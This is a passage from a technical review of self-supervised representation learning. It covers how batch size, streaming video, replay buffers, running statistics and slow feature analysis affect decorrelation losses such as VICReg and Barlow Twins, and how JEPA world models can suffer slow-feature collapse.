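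None of this guarantees good results in batches much smaller than 128, the smallest size in the VICReg tests. With 16 samples, the typical chance correlation is 0.26, and by the calculation above VICReg's best standard deviation falls to about 0.18. A weak correlation would emerge only after averaging over many more steps. Batch normalisation inside the encoder and projector would also work less well, because it relies on batch statistics. How much accuracy would be lost is an open question. It matters to anyone with a single GPU, because memory limits the batch size. Bardes and colleagues split a batch of 2,048 across 32 GPUs, and training with 64 images on each used 11.3 GB of memory per GPU.

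### Sharing statistics between devices

A program running on several devices can compute the penalty from all their samples together. Means and covariances are built from sums, so each device can add up its own samples and the devices can then combine their totals. Alternatively, they can exchange the embeddings themselves. For 2,048 samples and 8,192 dimensions, the embeddings of one view contain 17 million numbers and the covariance matrix contains 67 million, so exchanging embeddings transfers less data.

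The program should combine the devices' statistics before squaring them. If each of 32 devices computes its own penalty from 64 samples and the program averages the 32 results, the average is less noisy than a single penalty but has the same bias. The floor is then about 1.06 million, as it is for 64 samples, instead of 24,600 for the full batch. Gradients must also flow correctly through the exchange between devices, which is where the SimCLR bug described in the section on contrastive learning arose.

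The same point applies to *gradient accumulation*, which is commonly used to save memory on a single device by summing the gradients of several small batches before updating the weights. This exactly reproduces a large batch if the loss is an average over samples, but a covariance penalty is not such an average, so eight batches of 32 still have the bias and rank limit of 32 samples.

A program can avoid this by running the network twice. It first computes the embeddings of all 256 samples in small groups and keeps only the embeddings, which take little memory. From these it calculates the full penalty and its gradient for each embedding. It then runs the groups through the network again to pass those gradients back to the weights. The second pass adds computation, and batch normalisation inside the network still computes its statistics over each small group rather than the full batch.

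### Running estimates of the covariance

Another remedy is to combine samples from successive training steps. Zhu, Moraes and colleagues (2022), in *TiCo*, keep a running estimate of the covariance matrix:

$$C_t = \beta\,C_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac1n\sum_{b=1}^{n}z_bz_b^\top .$$

They scale the embeddings to length 1 and do not subtract the mean. The loss is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac1n\sum_b z_b^\top z_b' + \frac{\rho}{n}\sum_b z_b^\top C_t\,z_b ,$$

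where $\rho$ is a weight. The first term rewards agreement between views. The second is large for an embedding that points in a direction where recent embeddings were already common, so it pushes embeddings towards less used directions. The embeddings $z_b'$ come from a slow-moving copy of the network, as in BYOL.

The size of a single batch does not limit the rank of the running estimate. With $\beta = 0.9$ and batches of 256, the estimate is about as precise as one from a single batch of 4,900 samples, if the network changes slowly. Fixing each embedding's length at 1 also makes the inward pull harmless, because $\lVert z\rVert^4$ is then constant and has no gradient.

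Zhu and colleagues derive the TiCo loss from MoCo, a contrastive method that stores past embeddings and uses them as negatives. If the contrastive loss squares the similarities, it can be computed from the covariance matrix of the stored embeddings alone. At the 256 dimensions that TiCo uses, this matrix has about 65,500 entries, whereas 60,000 stored embeddings contain 15 million numbers. The relative saving is smaller for wider embeddings. At 8,192 dimensions, the matrix has 67 million entries, about a seventh of the 491 million numbers in 60,000 embeddings.

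The drawback is that the estimate includes embeddings from older versions of the network. These embeddings are nine steps old on average at $\beta = 0.9$, and 99 steps old at $\beta = 0.99$. If a covariance rises by 0.001 per step, the estimate is too low by 0.009 in the first case and 0.099 in the second. A higher $\beta$ reduces noise, but the regulariser may then penalise correlations that the network has already removed, or miss new ones. Chapman and colleagues point to the same difficulty in versions of Deep CCA that whiten with a running estimate, where the time constant needs extensive tuning.

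Zhu and colleagues found that embeddings from the faster network worked slightly better than those from the slow-moving copy, which might be expected to give a better estimate because they change less from step to step. They left the reason for future work.

TiCo reached 73.4% on ImageNet with a linear probe after 1,000 passes, close to the 73.2% of Barlow Twins and VICReg. With 10% of the labels, it reached 66.8%, against 69.7% for Barlow Twins. Zhu and colleagues report that TiCo does better than alternative methods with small batches, but the learning rate they give for their main experiments corresponds to a batch of 4,096. It is also hard to attribute any small-batch advantage to the running covariance alone, because TiCo shares its slow-moving copy with BYOL, which works with small batches without estimating covariance. When samples arrive one at a time, however, a covariance penalty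 needs some memory of earlier samples, since a single sample has no variance to measure.

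## What happens when the batch comes from a continuous stream?

A camera on a robot or a child's head can record thousands of nearly identical frames before the scene changes. If a program batches frames in the order they arrive, the batch statistics describe the current scene instead of the whole video. Adding more frames of the same scene does not correct this error, unlike the errors in the previous section, which shrink as a batch of independent samples grows.

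### Variation within and between scenes

The covariance of the embeddings over a whole video is the sum of two parts:

$$\Sigma = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(z\mid\text{scene})\big]}_{\text{within scenes}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[z\mid\text{scene}]\big)}_{\text{between scenes}} .$$

Within-scene variation is how much frames differ from the average of their own scene, for example because someone moves or the camera shakes. Between-scene variation is how much those averages differ, for example between a kitchen and a street. A shuffled batch contains both, but a batch of neighbouring frames from one scene contains only within-scene variation because it has only one scene average.

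To see how much is missing, suppose that a feature has variance $\sigma^2$ over the whole video, and that any two samples in a batch have correlation $\rho$. The batch variance depends only on the differences between pairs of samples:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_b (z_b-\mu)^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a<b}(z_a-z_b)^2 .$$

Each squared difference averages $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected batch variance is $(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$. The number of samples cancels out.

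With $\rho = 0.96$, a feature whose true standard deviation is 1 has a standard deviation of only about 0.2 in the batch. VICReg's hinge then scales the feature up until its batch standard deviation reaches 1, which raises the true standard deviation to 5. This amplifies the small differences between frames fivefold, including those caused by flicker or camera shake.

The covariance term goes wrong as well. Suppose two features each combine a scene signal of variance 0.96 with frame-to-frame variation of 0.04:

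| Pair of features | Correlation over the whole video | Correlation within one scene |
|---|---|---|
| Same scene signal, independent frame variation | 0.96 | 0 |
| Independent scene signals, same frame variation | 0.04 | 1 |

With single-scene batches, VICReg penalises the nearly uncorrelated pair and misses the redundant one.

Barlow Twins has a similar problem because it standardises over the batch. Suppose random cropping adds noise of variance 0.01 to each view of a feature with variance 1. In a shuffled batch, the two views have a correlation of 0.99. In a single-scene batch, the feature's variance falls to 0.04, so the same noise lowers the correlation to 0.8. The feature then contributes about 400 times as much to the invariance term, although the feature itself has not changed.

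Mixing scenes restores the variance quickly. If 256 frames come in equal numbers from two scenes, the expected batch variance is 0.52, and with 16 scenes it is 0.94. Restoring the covariances takes more scenes, because with only two, features that depend only on the scene are perfectly correlated, as in a batch of two samples.

### Predicting the change between frames

Daithankar, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of VICReg in *You Don't Need Strong Assumptions*. They argue that its variance and covariance terms assume batches large and varied enough to represent the data, and that consecutive video frames can push these terms towards the wrong target. They did not test VICReg on such batches, but one of their failed experiments is consistent with the criticism. When they added a loss that pushed the embeddings of consecutive frames apart, the variance of the embeddings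 exploded and training became unstable, with no gain in accuracy.

Their own method, Temporal Difference in Vision (TDV), models the differences between frames instead of suppressing or enlarging them. A frame encoder turns the current frame into $z_t$. A second network, the motion encoder, receives the pixel-by-pixel difference between the next frame and the current one, together with $z_t$, and outputs a change $\Delta z_t$. Training brings

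$$\hat z_{t+1} = z_t + \Delta z_t$$

close to the embedding of the next frame, which comes from a moving-average teacher. A constant encoder with $\Delta z_t = 0$ would satisfy this perfectly, so TDV adds a loss from DINO that compares the outputs of student and teacher after a projection head. The program also subtracts a running mean from the teacher's outputs. TDV therefore avoids variance and covariance penalties, but it still uses a statistic gathered over many samples. Without the running mean, accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier on ImageNet fell from 17.05% to 11.15%, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five.

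Daithankar and colleagues compared TDV with DINO and with iBOT, which adds the prediction of hidden image patches to DINO. They trained all three on about 220,000 short clips of hands handling objects. These results are for a small vision transformer:

| Test | TDV | DINO | iBOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling regions of everyday scenes (higher is better) | 10.54 | 10.71 | 10.60 |
| Labelling regions of street scenes (higher is better) | 37.54 | 39.85 | 39.34 |
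| Error in estimated motion (lower is better) | 9.84 | 13.03 | 11.31 |
| Average error in stereo depth (lower is better) | 4.25 | 3.64 | 3.50 |
| ImageNet linear probe, top five | 17.52% | 44.19% | 41.29% |

TDV is best at estimating motion, which is close to its training task, and far behind at recognising objects. Daithankar and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of crops and other alterations that teach a network what to ignore. Training also went through the clips 20 times, so these results do not show how well TDV would learn from a single continuous stream.

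### Replay buffers

A simpler remedy is to store past frames and draw each batch from the store, called a *replay buffer*. Purushwalkam, Morgado and Gupta (2022), in *The Challenges of Continuous Self-Supervised Learning*, modelled the effect by assuming that the relation between two frames weakens with every step between them. If successive frames have correlation $p$, the average over all pairs in $b$ successive frames is

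$$\bar\rho = \frac{2}{b(b-1)}\sum_{i<j}p^{\,j-i} .$$

This average replaces $\rho$ in the variance formula. With $p = 0.999$, the average correlation for 256 successive frames is 0.92, so a feature with a standard deviation of 1 appears to have a standard deviation of 0.28. If the 256 frames are instead drawn at random from the latest 16,384, the average correlation falls to 0.11 and the apparent standard deviation rises to 0.94.

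Real video is harder to handle because someone may stay in one room for hours. Purushwalkam and colleagues therefore proposed a *minimum-redundancy* (MinRed) buffer. When the buffer is full, the program deletes the stored image whose embedding is closest to that of another stored image. Over time, the buffer comes to hold frames that differ from one another.

They tested MinRed with SimSiam on two kinds of stream. One joined frames from the short videos of the Kinetics dataset, with either 16 or 64 frames from each video in a row. The other was KrishnaCam, which a graduate student recorded with a wearable camera over nine months. The table gives ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier:

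| Stream and buffer size | No buffer | Latest frames | MinRed | Shuffled frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics, 16 per video, 64,000 | 17.7% | 25.9% | 26.2% | 25.9% |
| Kinetics, 64 per video, 64,000 | 7.6% | 11.7% | 31.2% | 30.7% |
| KrishnaCam, 16,000 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 15.2% | 19.2% |
| KrishnaCam, 64,000 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 17.9% | 19.2% |

The runs without a buffer made five passes through the stream, and the buffered runs made one pass but used each frame about five times, so the gains from buffering do not come from extra training. On KrishnaCam, a buffer of the latest frames barely helps, while MinRed comes within 1.3 points of shuffling the whole video.

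If MinRed were combined with a decorrelation loss, the variances and covariances would describe the buffer, which overrepresents unusual frames, rather than the stream. A uniform sample of everything recorded so far avoids this. *Reservoir sampling* maintains such a sample even when the stream's length is unknown. Each new frame replaces a random stored one with a probability that falls steadily. Because the program stores images and re-encodes them, the embeddings also stay current, unlike those in TiCo's running covariance.

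Yang and Ren (2025), in *Memory Storyboard*, used reservoir sampling on 221 hours of video from a camera worn by a child between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Each batch combined 64 new frames with 448 from memory. They measured accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

| Training | SimCLR | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Reservoir of 50,000 frames | 38.0% | 26.7% |
| MinRed buffer of 50,000 frames | 38.7% | 25.6% |
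| Memory Storyboard | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| Shuffled frames | 44.0% | 29.0% |

A memory holding 0.27% of the frames recovers most of the performance lost to streaming. Memory Storyboard also divides recent video into segments averaging about three minutes, choosing the boundaries so that frames within a segment have similar embeddings. An additional contrastive loss pulls frames from the same segment together and pushes other frames away. The model thus learns from the variation between scenes, which a batch of neighbouring frames lacks. With SimSiam, this gave better results than shuffling the entire video.

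None of these buffer experiments used Barlow Twins or VICReg. The closest evidence comes from *How Well Do Unsupervised Learning Algorithms Model Human Real-time and Life-long Learning?* (Zhuang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022). In this study, networks received a child's recordings in order of age, mixed with earlier recordings from memory. BYOL, SimSiam and SwAV did worse than SimCLR and MoCo, which use negatives. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the difference to the low diversity of natural video, and adding negatives to BYOL greatly improved its results. According to Yang and Ren, SimCLR also beat Barlow Twins in this study. These results fit the idea that decorrelation losses need varied batches, but do not show that batch statistics caused the difference.

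### Similarity within batches and similarity between batches

In a video stream, unlike in shuffled data, the frames in each batch resemble one another and each batch resembles the next. Researchers disagree about which of these similarities does more harm.

Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, focus on the resemblance between successive batches. If two batches are nearly the same, so are their gradients, and training keeps moving the weights in one direction. Their remedy keeps a running average $c$ of past gradients and removes the part of the new gradient $g$ that points the same way:

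$$u = g - \frac{g\cdot c}{c\cdot c}\,c .$$

The program passes $u$ to the usual optimiser. In one test, a pretrained DINO network was trained further on video of a single walk through Venice, using a method with a moving-average teacher. Its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was then 6.1% with ordinary gradients and 64.5% with orthogonal gradients. Training from random weights reached only 3.5% with ordinary gradients and 8.2% with orthogonal ones, so orthogonal gradients are much better at preserving a good network than at training a new one.

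Han and colleagues also trained VideoMAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of a video clip, on two datasets of short videos. They compared shuffled clips with two sequential orders. The first order took the clips of each video in succession. The second filled each batch with one clip from each of many videos, and the next batch with the following clips of the same videos. On the dataset of hands handling objects, linear-probe accuracy was 19.0% with shuffled clips, 16.4% with the first order and 9.5% with the second, even though the second had more varied batches than the first. On Kinetics, the accuracies were much closer, at 20.3%, 19.3% and 18.7%.

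In *I Have a Stream*, Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with image encoders. They used a *masked autoencoder* (MAE), which hides most of an image and learns to reconstruct its pixels. Their stream was a video of a 12-hour walk through London. Each batch was a window of consecutive frames that moved forward one frame at a time.

They measured similarity with the features of DINOv2, as the average cosine between different frames in a batch. It was 0.665 for the London stream and 0.004 for shuffled ImageNet images. That comparison changes the content as well as the order, so they also trained on the London frames in three different orders. The last two columns give the accuracy of region labelling in street scenes:

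| Order of the frames | Similarity within batches | Similarity between batches | Small transformer | Larger transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 0.171 | 0.738 | 63.5 | 67.8 |
| Shuffled once, then a moving window | 0.171 | 0.999 | 63.9 | 68.8 |
| Original order | 0.665 | 1.000 | 61.3 | 58.2 |

Shuffling the frames a single time makes each batch varied but leaves successive batches almost identical, and it recovers all the lost accuracy. For MAE on this video, the main problem must therefore be similarity within batches. Han and colleagues' experiments don't contradict this, since even their first arrangement drew 512 clips from about 128 different videos. They show that similarity between successive batches can do harm even when each batch is varied, at least for one method and dataset.

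These similarities also show how much variance is missing, because for vectors of length 1, the variances of the features in a batch add up to one minus the average cosine. This sum is 0.335 for the original order and 0.829 for the shuffled frames, so a streaming batch contains about 40% of the variation in the video. A hinge on the standard deviation would enlarge such features by a factor of about 1.6. This is much less than the fivefold increase at $\rho = 0.96$, because the windows were long and the frames well spaced.

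Martinović and colleagues compared MAE with MoCo v3 and DINO on the London stream. After the whole network was fine-tuned on ImageNet, MAE reached 77.1% accuracy, DINO 72.7% and MoCo v3 68.7%. A network starting from random weights reached 71.9%, so pretraining with MoCo v3 lowered accuracy. They suggest that MoCo v3 pushes apart near-duplicates of the same scene.

Martinović and colleagues did not test Barlow Twins or VICReg. MAE computes its loss separately for each image but still lost almost ten points on street scenes with the larger transformer. Losses that compare the samples of a batch have an additional weakness. Contrastive and decorrelation penalties are nearly equivalent, which suggests that Barlow Twins and VICReg share this weakness with MoCo v3. The size of the effect is uncertain because they did not train MoCo v3 on shuffled London frames, so some of its poor result may come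 from the video or the settings rather than the frame order. The ranking also depends on the test. Zhuang and colleagues, who used frozen features and a memory of past recordings, found MAE worse than the methods that use negatives.

To improve streaming MAE, Martinović and colleagues added random colour changes, skipped some of the encoder's layers at random, and chose crops where the picture was changing. Each update also used only a random quarter of each window. The resulting method, StreamMAE, scored 69.0 on street scenes with the larger transformer, slightly above ordinary MAE with random batches. It did better with frames spaced further apart, scoring 69.0 at 3.75 frames per second and 65.2 at 15, although the slower rate gave the network only a quarter as many updates.

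### Sequences of tasks

Data can also change over longer periods. In a common test, a network trains on one group of classes after another, with the images shuffled within each group. Each batch lacks the variation between groups, but it still contains many different images, so the variance estimates are far better than in a batch of neighbouring frames. The main danger is that the network forgets features that aren't useful for the current group.

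Decorrelation losses do fairly well here. *Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2021) trained Barlow Twins on three datasets divided into such sequences, without replay or any other protection against forgetting. Forgetting was 71.4% lower than with supervised training on CIFAR-10, 69.7% lower on CIFAR-100 and 73.2% lower on Tiny ImageNet. It was also lower than with SimSiam, at similar accuracy. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) reported a less encouraging result on another sequence of image classes, where forgetting with Barlow Twins was more erratic than with supervised training but followed the same overall trend.

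Replay also helps with this kind of change. Purushwalkam and colleagues divided 14 million ImageNet images into four groups of related classes and trained SimSiam on each group in turn, with a gradual transition between them. SimSiam forgot earlier groups with every kind of buffer, but it forgot least with MinRed, which keeps unusual images from those groups.

### Running statistics

A program that cannot store images can store statistics instead. After each sample, it updates a running mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ for every feature:

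$$\mu \leftarrow \beta\mu + (1-\beta)z, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta v + (1-\beta)(z-\mu)^2 .$$

A running covariance works the same way. The program treats all these stored values as constants when it computes the gradient, because otherwise it would have to backpropagate through the entire stream. The current sample still provides a training signal. For example, if a feature's stored variance is too low, the loss can push the new value away from the stored mean.

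These averages must cover many scenes, or they repeat the error of the single-scene batch. In the model where successive frames have correlation 0.999, a feature with a true standard deviation of 1 has a running standard deviation of about 0.30 at $\beta = 0.99$ (roughly 100 frames) and 0.95 at $\beta = 0.9999$ (10,000 frames). The drawback, as in TiCo, is that longer averages include more outdated activations.

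### Slow feature analysis

Running statistics make it possible to use neighbouring frames as positive pairs. If the statistics came from a single-scene batch, VICReg's invariance term would pull neighbouring frames together while its variance term pushed the same frames apart. This conflict largely disappears if the variance is computed over a period much longer than the gap between paired frames.

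*Slow feature analysis*, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 2002, uses this combination. It looks for features $y$ that change as little as possible from one moment to the next:

$$\text{minimise}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[(y_{t+1}-y_t)^2\big] \quad\text{with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation between features.}$$

The conditions exclude constant and duplicate features, as VICReg's variance and covariance terms do. The idea is that important causes often change more slowly than the raw input. For example, a camera's pixel values change constantly as someone walks through a kitchen, but the scene is still a kitchen.

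Suppose a feature depends only on the scene, has variance 1 over the whole stream, and takes a new independent value every 1,000 frames. Its average squared change between frames is $2/1000 = 0.002$. For independent noise with the same variance, the average is 2, so the scene feature scores far better under slow feature analysis. If the variance were computed within a single scene, the scene feature would have zero variance and violate the unit-variance condition.

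### Learning from one sample at a time

Manu Halvagal and Friedemann Zenke (2023) turned the same principle into a learning rule for model neurons in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*. The rule is *local*, which means that the change in a connection depends only on the activity of the neurons at its two ends and on values stored nearby. For a connection with input $x_j$, an activation function $f$ and total input $a$, its main part is

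$$\Delta w_j \propto x_j\, f'(a)\Big[(z_{t-1}-z_t) + \lambda\,\frac{z_t-\mu}{v}\Big] .$$

The first term in the brackets moves the output towards its previous value. The second moves it away from its running mean. This is a form of *Hebbian learning*, in which connections grow stronger when the neurons they connect are active together. For an output one standard deviation from the mean, this push is $\lambda/\sqrt v$, so it grows as the variance $v$ shrinks. Another term reduces correlation between neurons in the same layer.

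Wiest (2026), in *Temporal Regularized Learning*, starts from VICReg and arrives at a similar rule, TEREL. Each layer stores the previous activation $p$, the running mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ of every neuron, and one matrix $M$ of running products between neurons. For each new sample, a layer goes through these steps:

1. It applies its weights and a ReLU to the output of the layer below, which gives its activations $z$.
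2. It combines the three terms of the loss into one error signal,

$$r = (z-p) \;-\; \lambda_V\max(0,1-v)\,(z-\mu) \;+\; \tfrac12\lambda_C\,A\,(z-\mu),$$

where $A$ is $M$ without its diagonal. The first part replaces VICReg's invariance term, the second its variance term and the third its covariance term. If the previous sample belongs to a different sequence, the program leaves out the first part.

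3. It sets $r$ to zero for inactive neurons and subtracts a small multiple of $M$ times the result. This gives one number $s$ for each neuron.
4. It changes each weight in proportion to $-s$ times the input on that connection.
5. It updates $M$ and the other stored values.

The update of $M$ includes products of the neurons' signals $s$, so neurons with similar signals come to inhibit each other more strongly, which is called *anti-Hebbian* learning. No error signal passes from one layer to another, and the program can run on one sample at a time.

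TEREL's variance push weakens as a feature shrinks, unlike the push in Halvagal and Zenke's rule. Its weight $\lambda_V$ therefore determines whether the feature collapses, as in VICReg with a hinge on the variance. In a simplified model with one feature, no covariance term and a correlation $c$ between successive activations, the feature shrinks to zero if $\lambda_V$ is below $1-c$. Wiest used $\lambda_V \approx 3$, which is above this threshold for any $c$. With that weight and $c = 0.7$, the variance would settle at about 0.9.

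Wiest tested TEREL on MNIST digits, using a network with two layers of 512 and 256 neurons. The stream consisted of groups of 16 images of the same digit, in random order, and the network went through it twice. A linear classifier then read both layers:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the pixels | 92.54% |
| Slow feature analysis | 90.07% |
| Random, untrained network | 95.09% |
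| TEREL, one sample at a time | 96.48% |
| TEREL, images in random order | 95.40% |
| TEREL without the temporal term | 94.98% |
| TEREL without the variance term | 15.36% |
| TEREL without the covariance term | Training diverges |
| Same objective without the locality limits | 98.41% |
| Supervised training | 98.44% |

Without the variance term, the typical variance of a feature fell to about 0.000014, so the running estimate prevents collapse. The version without locality limits processes 128 samples together and sends gradients through both layers. TEREL scores almost two points lower than this version because it learns locally.

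Wiest used the labels to order the stream so that images of the same digit were next to each other. The positive pairs therefore reveal which images belong to the same class, even though the update uses no labels. This makes it less surprising that the unrestricted version matches supervised training. With the images in random order, TEREL was only 0.3 points better than an untrained network, so most of its 1.4-point gain depends on the ordering.

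The groups were also short. With Wiest's setting of $\beta = 0.99$, the running variance covers about 100 images, or six groups, so it includes several digits. A scene in a real video may last thousands of frames, and TEREL would then need much slower averages or more widely spaced frames. Wiest names video and sensor streams, which change on several time scales at once, as the next step.

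## What happens in world models and reinforcement learning?

Recordings from a robot usually include its actions as well as its camera images. A *world model* uses both to learn what each action will do. In a JEPA world model, an encoder turns each observation into an embedding $s_t$, and a predictor $f$ estimates the next embedding from the current one and the action $a_t$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\rVert^2 .$$

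To plan, a program runs many possible action sequences through the predictor and picks the one whose final predicted embedding is closest to the embedding of a goal image. The planner uses the same embeddings that enter the loss, so any flaws in them affect planning directly. An image encoder is often trained with a projector, whose output enters the loss and which is discarded after training. This helps protect the encoder's own embeddings from such flaws.

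Like other JEPAs, a world model needs some defence against collapse. LeWorldModel, a widely used model from 2026, applies SIGReg. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) used VICReg's variance and covariance terms, computed separately at each time step over a batch of episodes, where an episode is one continuous recording. Such a batch contains many different scenes, so it avoids the problem of neighbouring frames described in the previous section. But differences between episodes can satisfy the penalties even if the embedding never changes within an episode.

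### An encoder that copies the background

Suppose that each episode shows a moving object in front of random noise, and that the noise stays fixed during the episode but differs between episodes. Sobal and colleagues considered an encoder that ignores the object and copies $D$ of the noise values, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Every term of the loss is then at its minimum:

1. The embedding stays the same throughout the episode, so a predictor that returns its input unchanged and ignores the action has zero error.
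2. Each feature has variance $\sigma^2$ over the batch, so VICReg's hinge is zero if $\sigma$ is large enough.
3. The noise values are independent of one another, so their covariances are zero, apart from chance correlations in a finite batch.

SimCLR's loss has the same weakness. With unlimited negatives, the loss is lowest when positive pairs match exactly and the embeddings spread evenly over a sphere. Copied Gaussian noise scaled to length 1 meets both conditions. Unscaled noise with variance 1 also meets SIGReg's Gaussian target.

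Later work calls this failure *slow-feature collapse*. The usual measurements would not reveal it, because over a batch of episodes the standard deviations are high, the correlations are near zero and the effective rank is close to $D$.

The proof shows only that the loss permits such an encoder. If the actions fully determine how the object moves, an encoder that also records the object's position can reach zero loss too. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two a network learns.

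### The moving-dot experiments

Sobal and colleagues generated a million short videos of a dot moving in a unit square. Each video had 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels, and each action gave the dot's next displacement. They added a background of either random pixels or CIFAR-10 photographs, which changed at every frame or stayed fixed for the whole video. After training, the model received only the first frame and the list of actions. A linear probe then estimated the dot's position from the predicted embeddings at all 17 steps.

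All the methods did well without a background and with one that changed at every frame. The encoder cannot predict such changing noise, so training favors leaving it out. With a fixed background, the models trained with VICReg and SimCLR failed, even though Sobal and colleagues tried 100 random settings for each noise type and level. A model trained to reconstruct the frames worked even at the highest noise level, where the brightest noise pixel was 1.5 times as bright as the dot. With the settings chosen for clean videos, however, the reconstruction model failed on changing random pixels, whereas VICReg and SimCLR needed no retuning there.

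A further test replaced the background with extra dots in separate colour channels. The actions controlled one dot, another moved at random, and a third stayed still during each video. The table gives the root-mean-square error in position:

| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
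| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Supervised training | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

VICReg located the stationary dot fairly well but did worse than an untrained network on the controlled dot. SimCLR had the same error on the controlled and random dots. That error was close to 0.180, which supervised training reached on the random dot, whose later movements were unpredictable. This suggests that SimCLR's embedding held the dots' starting positions but its predictor made little use of the actions.

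The *inverse dynamics* model learns to predict the action from two successive embeddings, so the embeddings have to record what the action changes. They encoded the controlled dot but not the stationary dot, which gives no information about the action.

A fixed background of 784 random pixels can easily fill the 512-dimensional embedding that Sobal and colleagues used. But the stationary dot, which has only two coordinates, was enough to cause the failure.

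### Why better penalties on single embeddings do not help

In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) generalised the proof to every regulariser that depends only on the distribution of individual embeddings, not on when they occur. These include variance and covariance penalties, whitening, entropy penalties and SIGReg. If backgrounds vary continuously, some function of the background alone has exactly the distribution that the regulariser targets. Because the background does not change within an episode, the function's value can also be predicted perfectly. A real dataset has a finite number of scenes, so the match is not exact, but a test on one batch could hardly detect the difference.

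Their second result concerns which features lead to a lower prediction loss. The loss cannot fall below the variance in the next embedding that is unpredictable from the full current state and the action. Suppose a feature of a robot arm has variance 1, and 5% of this variance is unpredictable because of contacts and slipping. The feature adds at least 0.05 to the loss, while a fully predictable background feature with the same variance adds nothing. The network cannot reduce the loss by shrinking the arm feature, because the regulariser keeps its variance up.

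A perfectly predictable arm feature would also add nothing, so the background would then only tie for the best solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not determine which tied solution is reached, and that this depends on the course of training. In their runs without a remedy, training led to the background solution. Replacing the true actions with those of another episode changed the predictions by less than 5% in all 15 runs.

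### Predicting actions from embeddings

Those runs used DROID, a set of real robot recordings in which the room, lighting and objects change from episode to episode. To keep information about the robot in the embedding, Zhang and colleagues added an inverse-dynamics term to the prediction loss and SIGReg. Under slow-feature collapse, the embedding is constant within each episode, so no network can infer the individual actions from it. If the actions are scaled to variance 1 and unrelated to the scene, the inverse-dynamics error is then at least 1, which adds at least 50 to the loss when the term has a weight of 50.

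They also tried a remedy that needs no record of the actions, a term that rewards any change between successive embeddings. The score below compares the planned path of the robot's hand with an expert's. A perfect match scores 100%, and a motionless arm scores 0%:

| Training | Final path score | Share of variance within episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg only | −81.0% | 1.1% |
| With a reward for change, weight 0.05 | 2.4% | 17% |
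| Weight 0.5 | −15.2% | 84% |
| Weight 5 | −6.0% | 92% |
| With inverse dynamics | 30.7% | 12% |

Rewarding change prevents the embedding from staying constant over time but does not make it useful. The reward favors a feature if the unpredictable share of the feature's movement is smaller than the reward's weight. That share was 0.51 for the features of the working model in the last row, and it is 0.5 for a light that flickers independently at each frame. Any weight large enough to keep the robot in the embedding would therefore also keep the flicker.

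SIGReg is still necessary. Without it, the effective rank fell to between 1 and 14 out of 384 at every inverse-dynamics weight, and planning did worse than keeping the arm still. With SIGReg but no inverse dynamics, the rank stayed high, but planning did hardly better than keeping the arm still. Effective rank therefore detects ordinary collapse but not slow-feature collapse.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether SIGReg could prevent the failure by itself if each of its tests included all the time steps of an episode. An encoder that copies the background then contributes many identical embeddings, which look less Gaussian than independent ones. With SIGReg's weight 16 times larger, plans became clearly worse than a motionless arm at pass 48 instead of pass 7, but every run still collapsed.

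If the background is the same in all episodes, copying it gives a constant representation, which SIGReg rules out. Zhang and colleagues therefore omitted inverse dynamics in simulations with a fixed camera and background. They built a hierarchy of world models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. Three levels raised planning success from 18% to 73% on a task in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze. The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost the details of its leg movements, so a tendency to keep slow features can also help.

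### One colour per episode

Bui, Pippos and Dayoub (2026), in *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models*, found both the harm and the benefit in LeWorldModel. They trained it on 10,000 simulated episodes of a robot arm with a cube, a drawer, a window and two buttons. For the harmful case, they chose one random colour per episode and mixed it equally with every frame. With clean frames, a linear probe could recover the positions of both the arm and the cube, but with the colour mixed in it could recover neither.

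This noise is much simpler than the random pixels of Sobal and colleagues, since three numbers specify the colour. Mixing in a colour also halves the contrast of the scene, and a test with the same colour in every episode would have shown whether the lower contrast matters. The result comes from a single training run. A version of the model that receives 3D points as well as their colours got worse but still recorded both positions, probably because the overlay did not change the points' coordinates.

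With clean frames, Bui and colleagues used the slow features deliberately, applying slow feature analysis to the trained embeddings and measuring the distance to the goal only along the 42 slowest directions. For the model with 3D points, these directions still encoded the cube's position well (a correlation of 0.95 with the true position) but the arm's poorly (0.47). Averaged over the two models and five tasks, planning success rose from 15.8% to 21.6%, probably because plans no longer scored well just for copying the arm's pose in the goal image. This works because objects in the simulation move only when the robot moves them, whereas in a room with changing daylight the slowest directions might encode the light.

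### Regularising deviations from a local average

Liu, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporally Centered SIGReg Improves LeWorldModel Representations for Robot Policy Learning*, changed the input to the regulariser instead of adding a term. They split each embedding into its average over a window of four frames and the deviation from that average:

$$z_t = \bar z_t + r_t .$$

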